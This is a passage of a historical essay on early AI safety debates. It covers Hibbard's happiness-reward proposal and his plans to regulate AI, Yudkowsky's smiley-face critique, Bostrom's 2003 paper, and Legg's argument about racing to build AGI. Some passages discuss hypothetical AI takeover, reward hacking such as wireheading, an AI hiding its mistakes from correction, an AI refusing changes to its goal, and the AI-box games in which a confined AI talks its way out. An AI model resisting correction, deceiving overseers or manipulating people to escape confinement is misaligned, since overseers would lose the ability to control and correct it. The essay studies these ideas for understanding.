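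Hibbard's own proposal relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that brings it reward. In a 2001 journal article, which Yudkowsky later quoted against him, he suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result permanently into more powerful machines, with people's happiness serving as reward and their unhappiness as punishment. The machines would also need a model of the world to predict what would make people happy in the long run. Hibbard compared such a machine to a baby who at first values only warmth, milk and smiles but comes to love its mother as it learns more about her.

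Yudkowsky and Hibbard were already arguing about this on SL4 in December 2002. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he was asking for too little, because he wanted only to defend people against AI and didn't ask how moral a mind could become. Hibbard answered that his book described a sort of heaven on earth.

### The critique of May 2003

Hibbard (2003) began *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted on 9 May, with politics. Yudkowsky had written in *Creating Friendly AI* that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". He also thought them unnecessary, since the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

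Hibbard also thought that the researchers' intentions would hardly matter, because their employers would set the AI's goals. Corporations would build AIs to pursue profit, and governments would build them to pursue political and military power. An independent researcher with a breakthrough would publish it, sell it or have it seized, as the US government had seized research on cryptography in the 1970s. In any case, the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not five-thousand-dollar ones. Hibbard expected the dangerous AIs to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He argued that only a strong public movement could make the owners protect everyone's interests, through laws like those on unsafe cars and pollution, with an agency to enforce them.

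Hibbard next criticised the wording of SIAI's guidelines, which described how an AI should learn and correct its own supergoal. He found no rigorous definition of "valid", "good", "mistaken" or "programmers' intentions" in the guidelines or the longer documents behind them. A wealthy organisation could therefore define these terms to suit itself and claim to have followed the guidelines.

*Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness, but Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could apply the definition. The AI would have to know most people well enough to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, and then work out an ideal form of altruism from the result. Until then, something had to guide its learning, and Yudkowsky had left that to the programmers.

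Hibbard's last complaint was that Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence was incomplete. It centred on Bayesian reasoning, the rules for updating probabilities on new evidence, whereas Hibbard considered learning from reward and sensory experience more fundamental. He thought this gap had led SIAI to list as safety features some abilities that any intelligent machine would have anyway. For example, one guideline required an AI to model the process that had created it, and Hibbard said that any good model of the world would include this. He used the same reasoning three years later in the argument over smiley faces.

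### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem was "people doing it by accident". He saw no real conflict of interest over an AI's values, because anyone who knew how to give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. He wrote that people who fought over the values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", since someone who tried to give an AI the goal of profit without knowing how would get a machine that did something else and probably killed them too.

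Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was assuming that AIs were ordinary tools, that many groups would improve them at about the same rate, and that an official could tell from a design whether it was safe. He rejected all three assumptions, but said that if AI did turn out that way, he might write the problem off as "ordinary politics". He conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete, and said he was alarmed that he didn't yet have a full specification. He had no hope of forcing Friendly AI on an unwilling builder, since he doubted he could explain the method even to people who devoted a lot of time to it.

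Yudkowsky was right that being able to choose an AI's values comes before any dispute over whose values to choose. But someone who can give an AI representative values may still prefer to give it selfish ones. Yudkowsky found it "hard to believe" that anyone who mastered this ability would use it for something so mean. Hibbard had criticised this trust in good intentions, and in 2000 Yudkowsky himself had guessed that a fifth of AI scientists didn't have good intentions.

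Hibbard told Yudkowsky on 11 May that he had never said safe AI would be easy, or denied that an AI could improve itself. He pointed out that officials already judged the safety of nuclear power stations, and that Americans had stopped building new ones when they still had doubts. He granted that governments fail too and that regulation might not produce safe AI, but said that unsafe AI was certain without it.

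Durant Schoon then repeated Yudkowsky's old argument that an AI with reasons for its values could reconstruct them. He added that an AI that merely obeyed might fill everybody with microscopic machines that kept them blissful. Hibbard answered that drugs don't make people happy in the long term, and that values "can only be derived from other values". An AI that judges whether its values are good must already have some standard of goodness, so its makers have to supply one. This is correct, and Bostrom had said much the same to Yudkowsky in 1999, but it doesn't show that human happiness is the right standard. Hibbard admitted that values might drift as AIs designed their successors. He hoped that an AI rewarded by people's happiness would keep people "in the loop", able to keep correcting it.

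### How fast, and how much time for laws

Goertzel commented on this dispute in his 23 May message about the speed of takeoff. He thought that only a soft takeoff would leave time for the safeguards that interested Hibbard, regulation and careful peer review, and that much of SIAI's writing was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", somewhere between the two, and didn't find that prospect very reassuring.

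Hibbard largely accepted this in a message of 26 May that also answered Yudkowsky's supporters. He thought the first truly intelligent machines could be decades away, because researchers were making no progress on connecting symbols to experience. He wrote that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses unless it links the word to how horses look, sound, smell and feel. After the first such machines, he expected the Singularity to take years or decades more, since even a very intelligent machine would need long experience to acquire good judgement. He predicted that the public would notice the early machines, become frightened and demand action. Until then, he thought regulation would do more harm than good.

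Hibbard also answered people who thought regulation could never work. He argued that the government had found brilliant people for the Manhattan Project and could do so again. Outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem", and could only hope that democracies would cooperate and develop advanced AI first.

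Goertzel's distinction explains a good deal of the disagreement. Hibbard agreed that if the Singularity came too quickly for governments to react, regulation would be too late. But laws passed before a danger becomes visible could matter even in a hard takeoff, because somebody still has to build the first AI. Hibbard's policy depended on slow progress mainly because he wanted to wait until machines alarmed people. Speed also doesn't settle who should choose an AI's values, since even an AI that improves overnight starts with the values its owners gave it.

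### One enforceable regulation

The same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, "in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would make a safe Singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Many SL4 members shared the Extropians' distrust of the state, but the challenge is fair even without that distrust.

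Hibbard posted a draft on 29 May and admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. The draft covered any machine that learned and could perform at least a set number of mathematical operations per second, perhaps 10^15. The machine's only initial value would have to be "human happiness", which an algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would measure from faces, voices and body language. Courts would settle disputes, and people could apply to exempt harmless programs that needed more computing power.

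In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. It would run competing designs, as the Manhattan Project had, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee it. Since few factories can make advanced chips, Hibbard wanted controls built into every chip faster than 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second, a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit. If someone linked enough of these chips to work on one problem, the chips would stop unless they had an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear material. A milder version would also license private projects, with inspectors inside the design teams and the burden of proof on the designers.

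Hibbard listed ways the plan could fail. Somebody might invent a vastly faster kind of computer, or Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at 10^11 operations per second, far below the plan's speed limit. He also imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and building an AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The fixed limit was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer Hibbard gave as an example, but a single high-end AI chip of the 2020s can exceed it.

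Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later, criticizing the required value. He wrote that an AI could satisfy it with a drug that produced euphoria, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The rule would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe "by eliminating intelligence".

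The draft met the first half of the challenge, because it was specific and inspectors could have enforced at least some of it. Whether it would have made anyone safer depends on whether the required value was a good one. If it wasn't, the law would have forced every legal project to make the same mistake and stopped anyone from using a better design. That is a strong argument against writing one researcher's theory into law, but it doesn't apply to licences, chip controls or a rule that designers must show their machines to be safe, all of which Hibbard could have kept without the clause about happiness.

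Yudkowsky also argued that democracy had "known bugs", and that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or SIAI. He later wrote that the institute's contempt for the general public reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In May 2006, Hibbard asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006) whether SIAI meant to build an AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce its design without governments.

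### Collective Volition

By then Yudkowsky had a new theory, Collective Volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on that. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought this was an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he thought it still ignored politics, and he expected the US government to take over any small group that came close to building true AI. He doubted that humanity's wishes would converge on one answer, and asked what would stop other people from building an AI if those wishes didn't converge. He also thought that predicting what people want was a basic part of intelligence. Apart from that prediction, the theory looked to him much like his own, except that he wanted people and the AI to keep influencing each other, while SIAI wanted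 to compute a "final" answer in advance.

### Tiny smiley faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom was editing. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether a superintelligence with those values would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also told a story about the US Army. *Magical Categories* later gave a fuller version, in which researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source and said the story might not be true.

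Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky on 5 June that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He said that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and tiny pictures would not fool it. He had also changed his proposal in 2004 so that the AI would keep learning what happiness was, guided by whether people agreed with it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a summary for the book's readers, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

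Yudkowsky gave his main answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell the two apart, just as any computer can tell that two image files are different. But it also has to sort them into things it wants and things it doesn't. Suppose its trainers label some smiles as good and some dogs, cats and boats as bad. These examples fit a rule that counts only living people's smiles as good, but they also fit one that counts smiley faces too. Because the trainers never showed it a molecular smiley face, their labels don't indicate which rule they meant.

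Even in a tiny case, labelled examples can leave many possible rules open. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to divide them into good and bad. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, six are unlabelled, and 2^6, or 64, of the divisions still fit every label. With realistic pictures the number is far larger. More intelligence doesn't reduce it, because all the remaining rules fit the evidence equally well. The AI's choice among them depends on how its designers made it generalise.

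This answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction. Someone who knows that a drink contains saccharin instead of sugar may like it just as much, because knowing the difference doesn't change the taste. In the same way, an AI could know that a galaxy of smiley faces would horrify its makers and still find it rewarding. Yudkowsky had written on 6 June, "The AI *is* the code." The AI doesn't read its program and reject it if it seems wrong.

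Hibbard gave a better reply on 15 June, when he told Yudkowsky that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about what things are, and that almost everybody agrees a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people about such things would learn to sort them as people do. This would guard against smiley faces, but only if the AI already had the right idea of what counts as people agreeing, which its trainers would also have to teach it from examples. Yudkowsky had already imagined a way this could go wrong, in which an AI made tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

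Yudkowsky claimed more than he had shown, though. He told Hibbard he was arguing that the proposal would destroy the world, but his examples show only that the training data doesn't rule this out. To show that this outcome was likely, he would have needed to know how the AI generalised, and no such AI existed. He also argued that a young AI couldn't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would correct it for wanting them until it was too powerful to stop. This argument is strongest for a hard takeoff. If AIs became stronger gradually, some would probably make the same kind of mistake on a small scale first, and people could retrain them, unless the AIs had learned to hide their mistakes.

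The goal itself was also a problem. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI might learn exactly what a human smile is and still be a disaster, because it could tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start copying them. This is a strong objection to rewarding an AI for smiles, but Hibbard wanted the AI to care about long-term happiness and regarded expressions only as a way to measure it. He assumed the AI would come to care about happiness itself as it learned, just as a baby comes to love its mother. But an AI that learns more about the world may only find better ways to get the same reward. A baby comes to love its mother because human brains develop that way, and Hibbard didn't explain how to build a machine that would do the same.

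On 7 June Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of the idea, in which the AI would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human, understand what gave each person lasting happiness, and help the unhappiest most. It would average people's happiness, so that it gained nothing by creating more people, and count the dead as being as unhappy as possible. The rule about the dead removes an incentive to kill unhappy people. If two people score 8 and 2 out of 10, the average is 5, and killing the unhappy one would raise it to 8 if only the living counted. If the dead count as zero, the same killing lowers the average to 4.

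Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic* and didn't discuss them in detail. An SL4 member objected that the AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) said he had dealt with this in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which also called for a broad political movement to regulate machines' motives.

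Both men had moved on from their original proposals. Hibbard no longer wanted to fix an AI's recognition of happiness in advance, though he wasn't sure that doing so would end badly. Three years after Hibbard had complained that Yudkowsky's theory was unfinished, Yudkowsky said he couldn't think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except possibly one piece of standard mathematics. His reasons for abandoning the proposals had little to do with wealthy organisations. He still thought the work's criticisms of other methods were sound.

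### Hibbard's position in 2012

Hibbard discussed these issues again with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, between April and July 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he said he took the technical problems seriously and was working on them, but thought the political ones were harder. He was more afraid of an AI that perfectly learned the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else on their behalf than of one that failed to learn human values.

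Hibbard still believed that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", the same point Yudkowsky had made with his smiley-face example. Hibbard then argued that since every reasonable person regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, almost any adequate way of combining people's values would lead an AI to avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that some people think there are fates worse than death, and that nobody had defined "human" precisely enough for a machine. Hibbard revised his claim to say that extinction was nearly the worst outcome. His argument is plausible for an AI that already cares about what people value, but it gives no method for building one, and he acknowledged that he had no proof of a solution.

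Hibbard had also come to accept that a reinforcement learning AI that only seeks rewards sent to it from outside has serious problems, and he was writing papers on AIs that judge outcomes by their own model of the world.

Hibbard thought AI could not be slowed down, because businesses, investors, armies and medical researchers all had strong reasons to speed it up. He wanted a popular movement like those for consumer safety, civil rights and arms control, and wanted AI experts to warn the public about domination by a small group. Muehlhauser was more hopeful about delay. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to stop, or getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared this might start an arms race. He doubted that the public could make wise decisions about AI, but thought experts might do no better. Later that year the institute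 awarded Hibbard its prize for the best paper on AGI safety.

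## 2000 to 2010: The few who came to share the concern

Hibbard feared a badly designed superintelligence as much as Yudkowsky did, but he never supported the Singularity Institute's project. Many others also thought the danger was real but doubted Yudkowsky's method or, like Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, set out to build AGI anyway. In the institute's first ten years, only a handful of people from the mailing lists worked on Friendly AI or funded it, and a few more praised it from outside.

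### Brian Atkins and the convinced members of SL4

Brian Atkins helped found and fund the institute, and signed his messages as its director. By the autumn of 2000 he expected advanced AI soon. In an exchange about regulation, he told Finney to consider "the next 20 years (max)", in which he thought hackers and scientists everywhere would be inventing AIs.

He stated his concern most clearly in an argument about money. That October, Yudkowsky was defending donations to the Extropy Institute. He supposed that it would spend a million dollars before the Singularity and contribute 0.01% to a good outcome. With six billion people alive, this would be equivalent to saving 600,000 lives, or six for every ten dollars. He got the same figure by supposing that the institute brought the Singularity forward by four days, since about 150,000 people died each day. Samantha Atkins replied that the Singularity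 might destroy billions of lives instead of saving them. Brian Atkins answered that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity. He thought the list's discussions made a friendly Singularity more likely, because at least some AI researchers were getting "more awake regarding the all important friendly AI issue".

Samantha Atkins had asked how anyone knew that the outcome of the Singularity would be good, and his answer supports only half of the calculation. Money that makes a good outcome more likely could save lives, but bringing the Singularity forward by four days saves nobody if the outcome is bad.

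Brian Atkins didn't explain in these messages what had persuaded him. He helped found the institute in July 2000, two months before Yudkowsky started writing "Friendly AI", and in November he said that the plans didn't yet include an off switch. He may therefore have joined a project to reach the Singularity quickly and become concerned about the AI's goals at about the same time as Yudkowsky. The institute's tax return for 2000 gives its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, but the founders presumably filled it in after the year ended.

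*My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes a change of mind more directly. Its writer joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably because of an interest in nanobots or cryonics, and followed Yudkowsky to SL4. Yudkowsky's arguments convinced the writer and many other members, but they found they couldn't help. "We were all too stupid," the writer recalls. Yudkowsky once became so frustrated by the writer's attempts at basic probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

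Yudkowsky also set a high standard for helpers. In April 2003 he wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book about rationality. So the number of people who worked on Friendly AI is a poor measure of how many believed in it.

### Praise from Porter and Drexler

In September 2000 Yudkowsky named Mitchell Porter as someone who saw the problem the way he did. The following February, in *Six theses on superintelligence*, Porter (2001) divided the subject into a theory of how a mind can improve itself, which he considered a matter for computer science, and the "problem of the initial conditions", which he considered ethical and political.

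Porter guessed that there was one best general strategy for becoming more intelligent, and that it resembled calculating Chaitin's halting probability. This is the chance that a computer given a random program will eventually stop. A computer can estimate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped. The total approaches the true value, but the computer can never determine how close it is. If self-improvement works like this, Porter reasoned, then once people know the strategy, the fastest and largest hardware will probably win an intelligence race.

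A mind's goals would then have little effect on whether it won. Porter thought a self-improving AI could start with almost any goals and still become superintelligent, as long as pursuing them didn't interfere with its self-improvement. Such a mind would use its intelligence only as a tool for achieving its goals. This view contradicts Voss's hope that a rational machine would also be moral, and it gives designers a strong reason to care about an AI's first goals.

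Porter said Yudkowsky had made the best observation on the subject, that an AI can seek superintelligence as a subgoal of Friendliness. He called this the best starting point he had seen, but he still wanted to know what the Friendly supergoal should be and how to make sure the AI interpreted it in a Friendly way. Critics had asked Yudkowsky much the same questions the previous autumn. Porter was therefore endorsing an approach rather than a finished design. He didn't say what led him to it, and since Yudkowsky already counted him as an ally in 2000, the theses may not reflect a recent change of mind.

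Eric Drexler's support was more prominent but less detailed. Yudkowsky printed it at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, beside Goertzel's. Drexler wrote that the Singularity Institute was starting work on one of the largest "blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". This is high praise for the choice of subject, but it doesn't show whether he expected the design to work. He was already closer to the concern than most people, because the Foresight Institute, which he chaired, was writing safety guidelines for a technology that didn't exist yet. He also had a connection with Yudkowsky, who had given a talk on Friendly AI at a Foresight gathering in 2000. When the Singularity Institute became a charity the next year, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on Foresight's website, introduced Yudkowsky as a Senior Associate.

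Max More included Friendly AI in his conference programme but didn't take up the cause. In March 2001, he asked the list for comments on a session called "Ensuring friendly super-intelligence", with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Paul Churchland among the possible speakers (More 2001, *EXTRO-5*). His outline also included the topic "Why relinquishment cannot work", so he hadn't softened his opposition to Joy.

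### Samantha Atkins and the slower Singularity

Samantha Atkins took the danger seriously throughout, and her doubts about Yudkowsky's project grew out of that concern. On 2 October 2000, she replied to Leitl's claim that an AI would have no use for people apart from their atoms. If that was true, she said, every human being should work to make sure nobody ever built one. She said she would be a "technophobe" if she thought people could do no better. But she didn't accept that survival and growth would be a superintelligence's only drives.

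She had also questioned why an AI would kill everyone to protect itself. She argued that an AI able to reprogram itself would soon reach a point where people couldn't destroy it without destroying themselves, so it would have no need to kill them. Her argument doesn't address an AI that would kill people to use their atoms.

Samantha Atkins planned to prepare for a slow Singularity and try to bring one about. In September she admitted that she didn't know in detail how to do this, but thought that a little more control for a little longer might decide whether billions of people lived or died. She imagined people directing several AI agents of varying ability, and in October she described intelligent assistants that would help people with whatever mattered to them. People would come to trust these assistants as they became more general. She thought a superintelligence built "in the basement"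 and sprung on the world one morning would cause the most fear and have the greatest chance of a very bad outcome.

In May 2001, Yudkowsky told her that a significant faction considered the slow scenario silly. He thought it absurd to expect AI to reach human level and then stay there for fifty years. She answered that he was missing the point, because a slower Singularity would probably be better for people even if it was less likely. She didn't believe that anyone could make an AI that "flashes to superintelligence" within a decade or two and turns out both Friendly and wise, though she said she would be happy to be wrong.

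Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen, while she was recommending what people should try to make happen. Her plan could work only if people had some influence over the speed of the Singularity, which he denied. But his plan also needed time, because a fast Singularity would come from whichever AI was ready first, whether or not its makers had finished working on Friendliness.

### Bostrom's paper of 2003

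Nick Bostrom took these arguments to an academic audience in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page paper in a conference volume on decision-making in humans and machines. He had asked for built-in values in 1998, when Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer, so he wasn't one of Yudkowsky's converts. But in the 2003 paper he used Yudkowsky's vocabulary, writing that a superintelligence's top goal "should be friendliness", and cited *Creating Friendly AI*.

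Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought the first one might well have no rivals and be able to block any attempt to interfere with its top goal, so the whole future could depend on the goal its designers chose. That goal could be arbitrary. His example was an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Minsky's Goldbach story and Yudkowsky's Riemann story make a similar point, but Bostrom's example became more famous.

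Much else in the paper would have been familiar to a subscriber. Bostrom warned against attributing human motives to machines, and said that the last step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. He also thought that an AI confined to an isolated computer might talk its way out, and cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from a game that Yudkowsky played on SL4. Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to persuade another member, through typed messages, to release him. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he played twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, and both let him out. Two games between people show that a determined person can sometimes win such an argument, but they are weak evidence of how often a machine would.

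Bostrom also addressed goal drift. He wrote that a true friend wants to go on caring about you and wouldn't choose to become somebody who wants to hurt you. Similarly, an AI with the top goal X will refuse to replace it with Y if the change would make X less likely. He limited this claim to deliberate changes and to AIs with a clearly identified top goal. Goertzel had argued the year before that an AI's idea of Friendliness might change by accident while it rewrote something else, and Bostrom's argument doesn't rule that out.

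He was closer to Hibbard than to Yudkowsky in warning that the builders might make a superintelligence serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. He thought the benefits could be so large that even a tiny share would guarantee each person a very long and very good life, so including everyone mattered more than arguing over the exact division. For difficult questions of value, he suggested asking the superintelligence how people would judge the outcomes if they had thought about them for a very long time with better memory and more intelligence. Yudkowsky based Collective Volition on a similar idea the following year.

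Bostrom later warned about superintelligence, but in this paper he recommended building it "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued, as Yudkowsky often had, that it could protect people from other dangers, especially weapons made with nanotechnology. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% chance (Bostrom gave no figures). If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, humanity has a 70% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. But if people used the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance would rise to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and waiting would be slightly better. The argument for speed therefore depends on how much safety research can achieve in the time available, which Bostrom didn't discuss.

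He left out the Sysop and most of the list members' objections. For example, he mentioned that anyone could copy an artificial mind cheaply, but not Leitl's claim that the copies would compete and evolve. Academic readers therefore got many of the lists' conclusions without much of the dispute behind them.

### A small institute

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, when it was still tiny compared with Webmind at its height. It formally launched Flare, its programming language, that July and cancelled the project in 2003. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002, and in 2004 an executive director, Tyler Emerson, and an advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, a long-standing member of SL4.

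The institute's first major donor from outside the lists was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, Thiel offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000, and it raised the full amount. Goertzel became director of research in 2007, although he had never accepted Yudkowsky's design. He worked only on projects related to OpenCog, an open-source AI system based partly on Novamente's code, and stepped down in 2010.

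Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded the institute's finances in notes of a conversation with its staff. Gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and the institute reported losing $118,803 to theft that year, almost a fifth of its receipts. By February 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year. It had four full-time employees, whose salaries came to about $226,000, and several research fellows who received room and board and in some cases a small stipend. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of this, at least a third of the total.

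The number of donors in the first decade is harder to establish. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 distinct donors since 2000, but that figure covers more than twenty years, so the early total must have been smaller.

The staff told Karnofsky that one of their main research questions was how to build something that could "keep modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal". Goertzel had raised the same problem with Yudkowsky in 2002, and the institute evidently hadn't solved it. The staff thought a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they had neither the theory nor the team to start one.

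Karnofsky's position was much like Samantha Atkins's. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one would do enormous good, but he doubted that the institute's work would help. He noticed that many impressive people spoke at its conferences but few explicitly endorsed its mission. Some supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, because so many lives were at stake. He rejected this reasoning. The institute's staff said they didn't rely on it either, although Yudkowsky's calculation about six lives for ten dollars had come close to it.

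### Why these people agreed

Fewer than a dozen early supporters left a clear record of their views, and most never said what had changed their minds, so any explanation is partly guesswork. They may already have expected a hard takeoff. Brian Atkins thought a rival AI might wake up within three years, and Bostrom thought the final step might take days. Hanson and Finney expected slower progress and were much less worried. But Leitl expected as sudden a takeoff as anyone, and he wanted to stop the research instead of designing a Friendly AI, while Hibbard worried about AI despite expecting decades of gradual progress. Expecting a fast takeoff seems to have made people take the subject seriously without making them favour Yudkowsky's answer. It is also unclear whether that expectation came first. In 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to persuade Goertzel that takeoff would be rapid in the same discussions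 where they debated Friendly AI, and other people may have accepted both ideas together.

The arguments themselves clearly persuaded some people. The SL4 memoir says so, and Porter credited a particular idea of Yudkowsky's. The institute's staff also told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, found nobody, and became a donor. That story is second-hand, and the people telling it were asking to be taken seriously. The memoir has a different weakness, because its writer stayed in the community for more than twenty years, and members who lost interest had less reason to write about how they joined. Other subscribers read the same arguments and remained unconvinced. Bostrom and Voss had wanted machines with human purposes before Yudkowsky argued for them, so their concern can't have come from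 his case for Friendly AI.

Personal ties probably explain who gave time and money better than they explain who agreed. Two of the institute's three founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, came to share a surname, and Drexler knew Yudkowsky's work through Foresight. But Leitl, Hanson and Samantha Atkins also knew Yudkowsky from the mailing lists and argued with him at length without joining him. By 2010, people no longer usually found the institute through a mailing list. Several of its larger donors first came across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing that February.

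## 2008 to 2026: Whether safety must be solved before AGI is built

By 2008 the Singularity Institute had spent eight years preparing to build a self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky still hadn't started writing one. That September he said this was because he had come to believe that nobody should build a superhuman AI before knowing how to make it safe. Legg and Goertzel thought that people could learn how to make AI safe only by building it, and members of the early lists were still arguing about this in 2026.

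### Why Yudkowsky stopped planning to code

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realizing in late 2002 what the AI he had planned in 1997 would really have done. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI earlier but had kept planning to write code, partly for status. Other AI researchers respected people who had code, or who needed only money to write some, and lost interest in anyone who admitted to not being ready. He had also never quite believed that the future could go wrong. He compared his younger self to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but doesn't feel that one could kill him.

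The younger Yudkowsky had careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, several of which he had posted to the Extropians list. The older Yudkowsky thought they had all missed the point. In his view, even the best available project could kill everyone, because being better than the alternatives doesn't make a project safe, and a clever argument for taking a risk doesn't make the risk smaller. He concluded that the only rule that could have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe.

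Builders often told him that he couldn't be sure their designs would fail. He replied that safe designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, so their objection was like asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

Yudkowsky was right that a project can be better than its rivals and still be unsafe. If the best project has a 2% chance of making a safe AI and the others have a 1% chance, all of them will probably end in disaster. But the best project may still be right to continue, because the others may carry on without it. Stopping helps only if the extra time makes a safe design much more likely and nobody else builds an AI first.

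### Legg and the race to be first

Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, raised this problem in the comments on the post. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, which set out to build general AI and is now part of Google.

Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so people who insisted on solving it beforehand were unlikely to build one first.

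Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that speed has no value unless the plan leads somewhere good, and that a builder who leaves out Friendliness is "just working for destruction" rather than reaching the same goal sooner. Nesov accepted that thinking about AGI designs might teach people something about Friendliness, as studying statistics might, as long as they didn't seriously try to build an AGI.

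Yudkowsky said that builders couldn't add Friendliness to a finished AGI as a module. He saw the problems of Friendly AI as AGI problems with most of the possible solutions ruled out. He said he had already worked out a handful of basic problems, and that builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He told Legg that you had to "turn your back on your rivals and the ticking clock" to see what the problem required.

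Legg thought this strengthened his case. If most solutions were ruled out, one small group was attempting a harder problem than everyone else with fewer methods, and its work would probably never affect the future. He had found that most AI researchers, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades, thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts". If one of them was going to build such a machine, Legg preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because a provably safe design would be useless if an earlier AGI had already killed everyone.

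Nesov then conceded that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success counted as a design for Friendly AI, though perhaps not a good one. He said people should use it if disaster was otherwise 99.9% certain.

A commenter posting as Yvain asked how much research it would take before going ahead had a better expected result than waiting. The answer depends on the chance *q* that a careful project's AI is safe, the chance *r* that the project is first, and the chance *s* that a rival's AI is safe. The chance of a good outcome is *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *s*.

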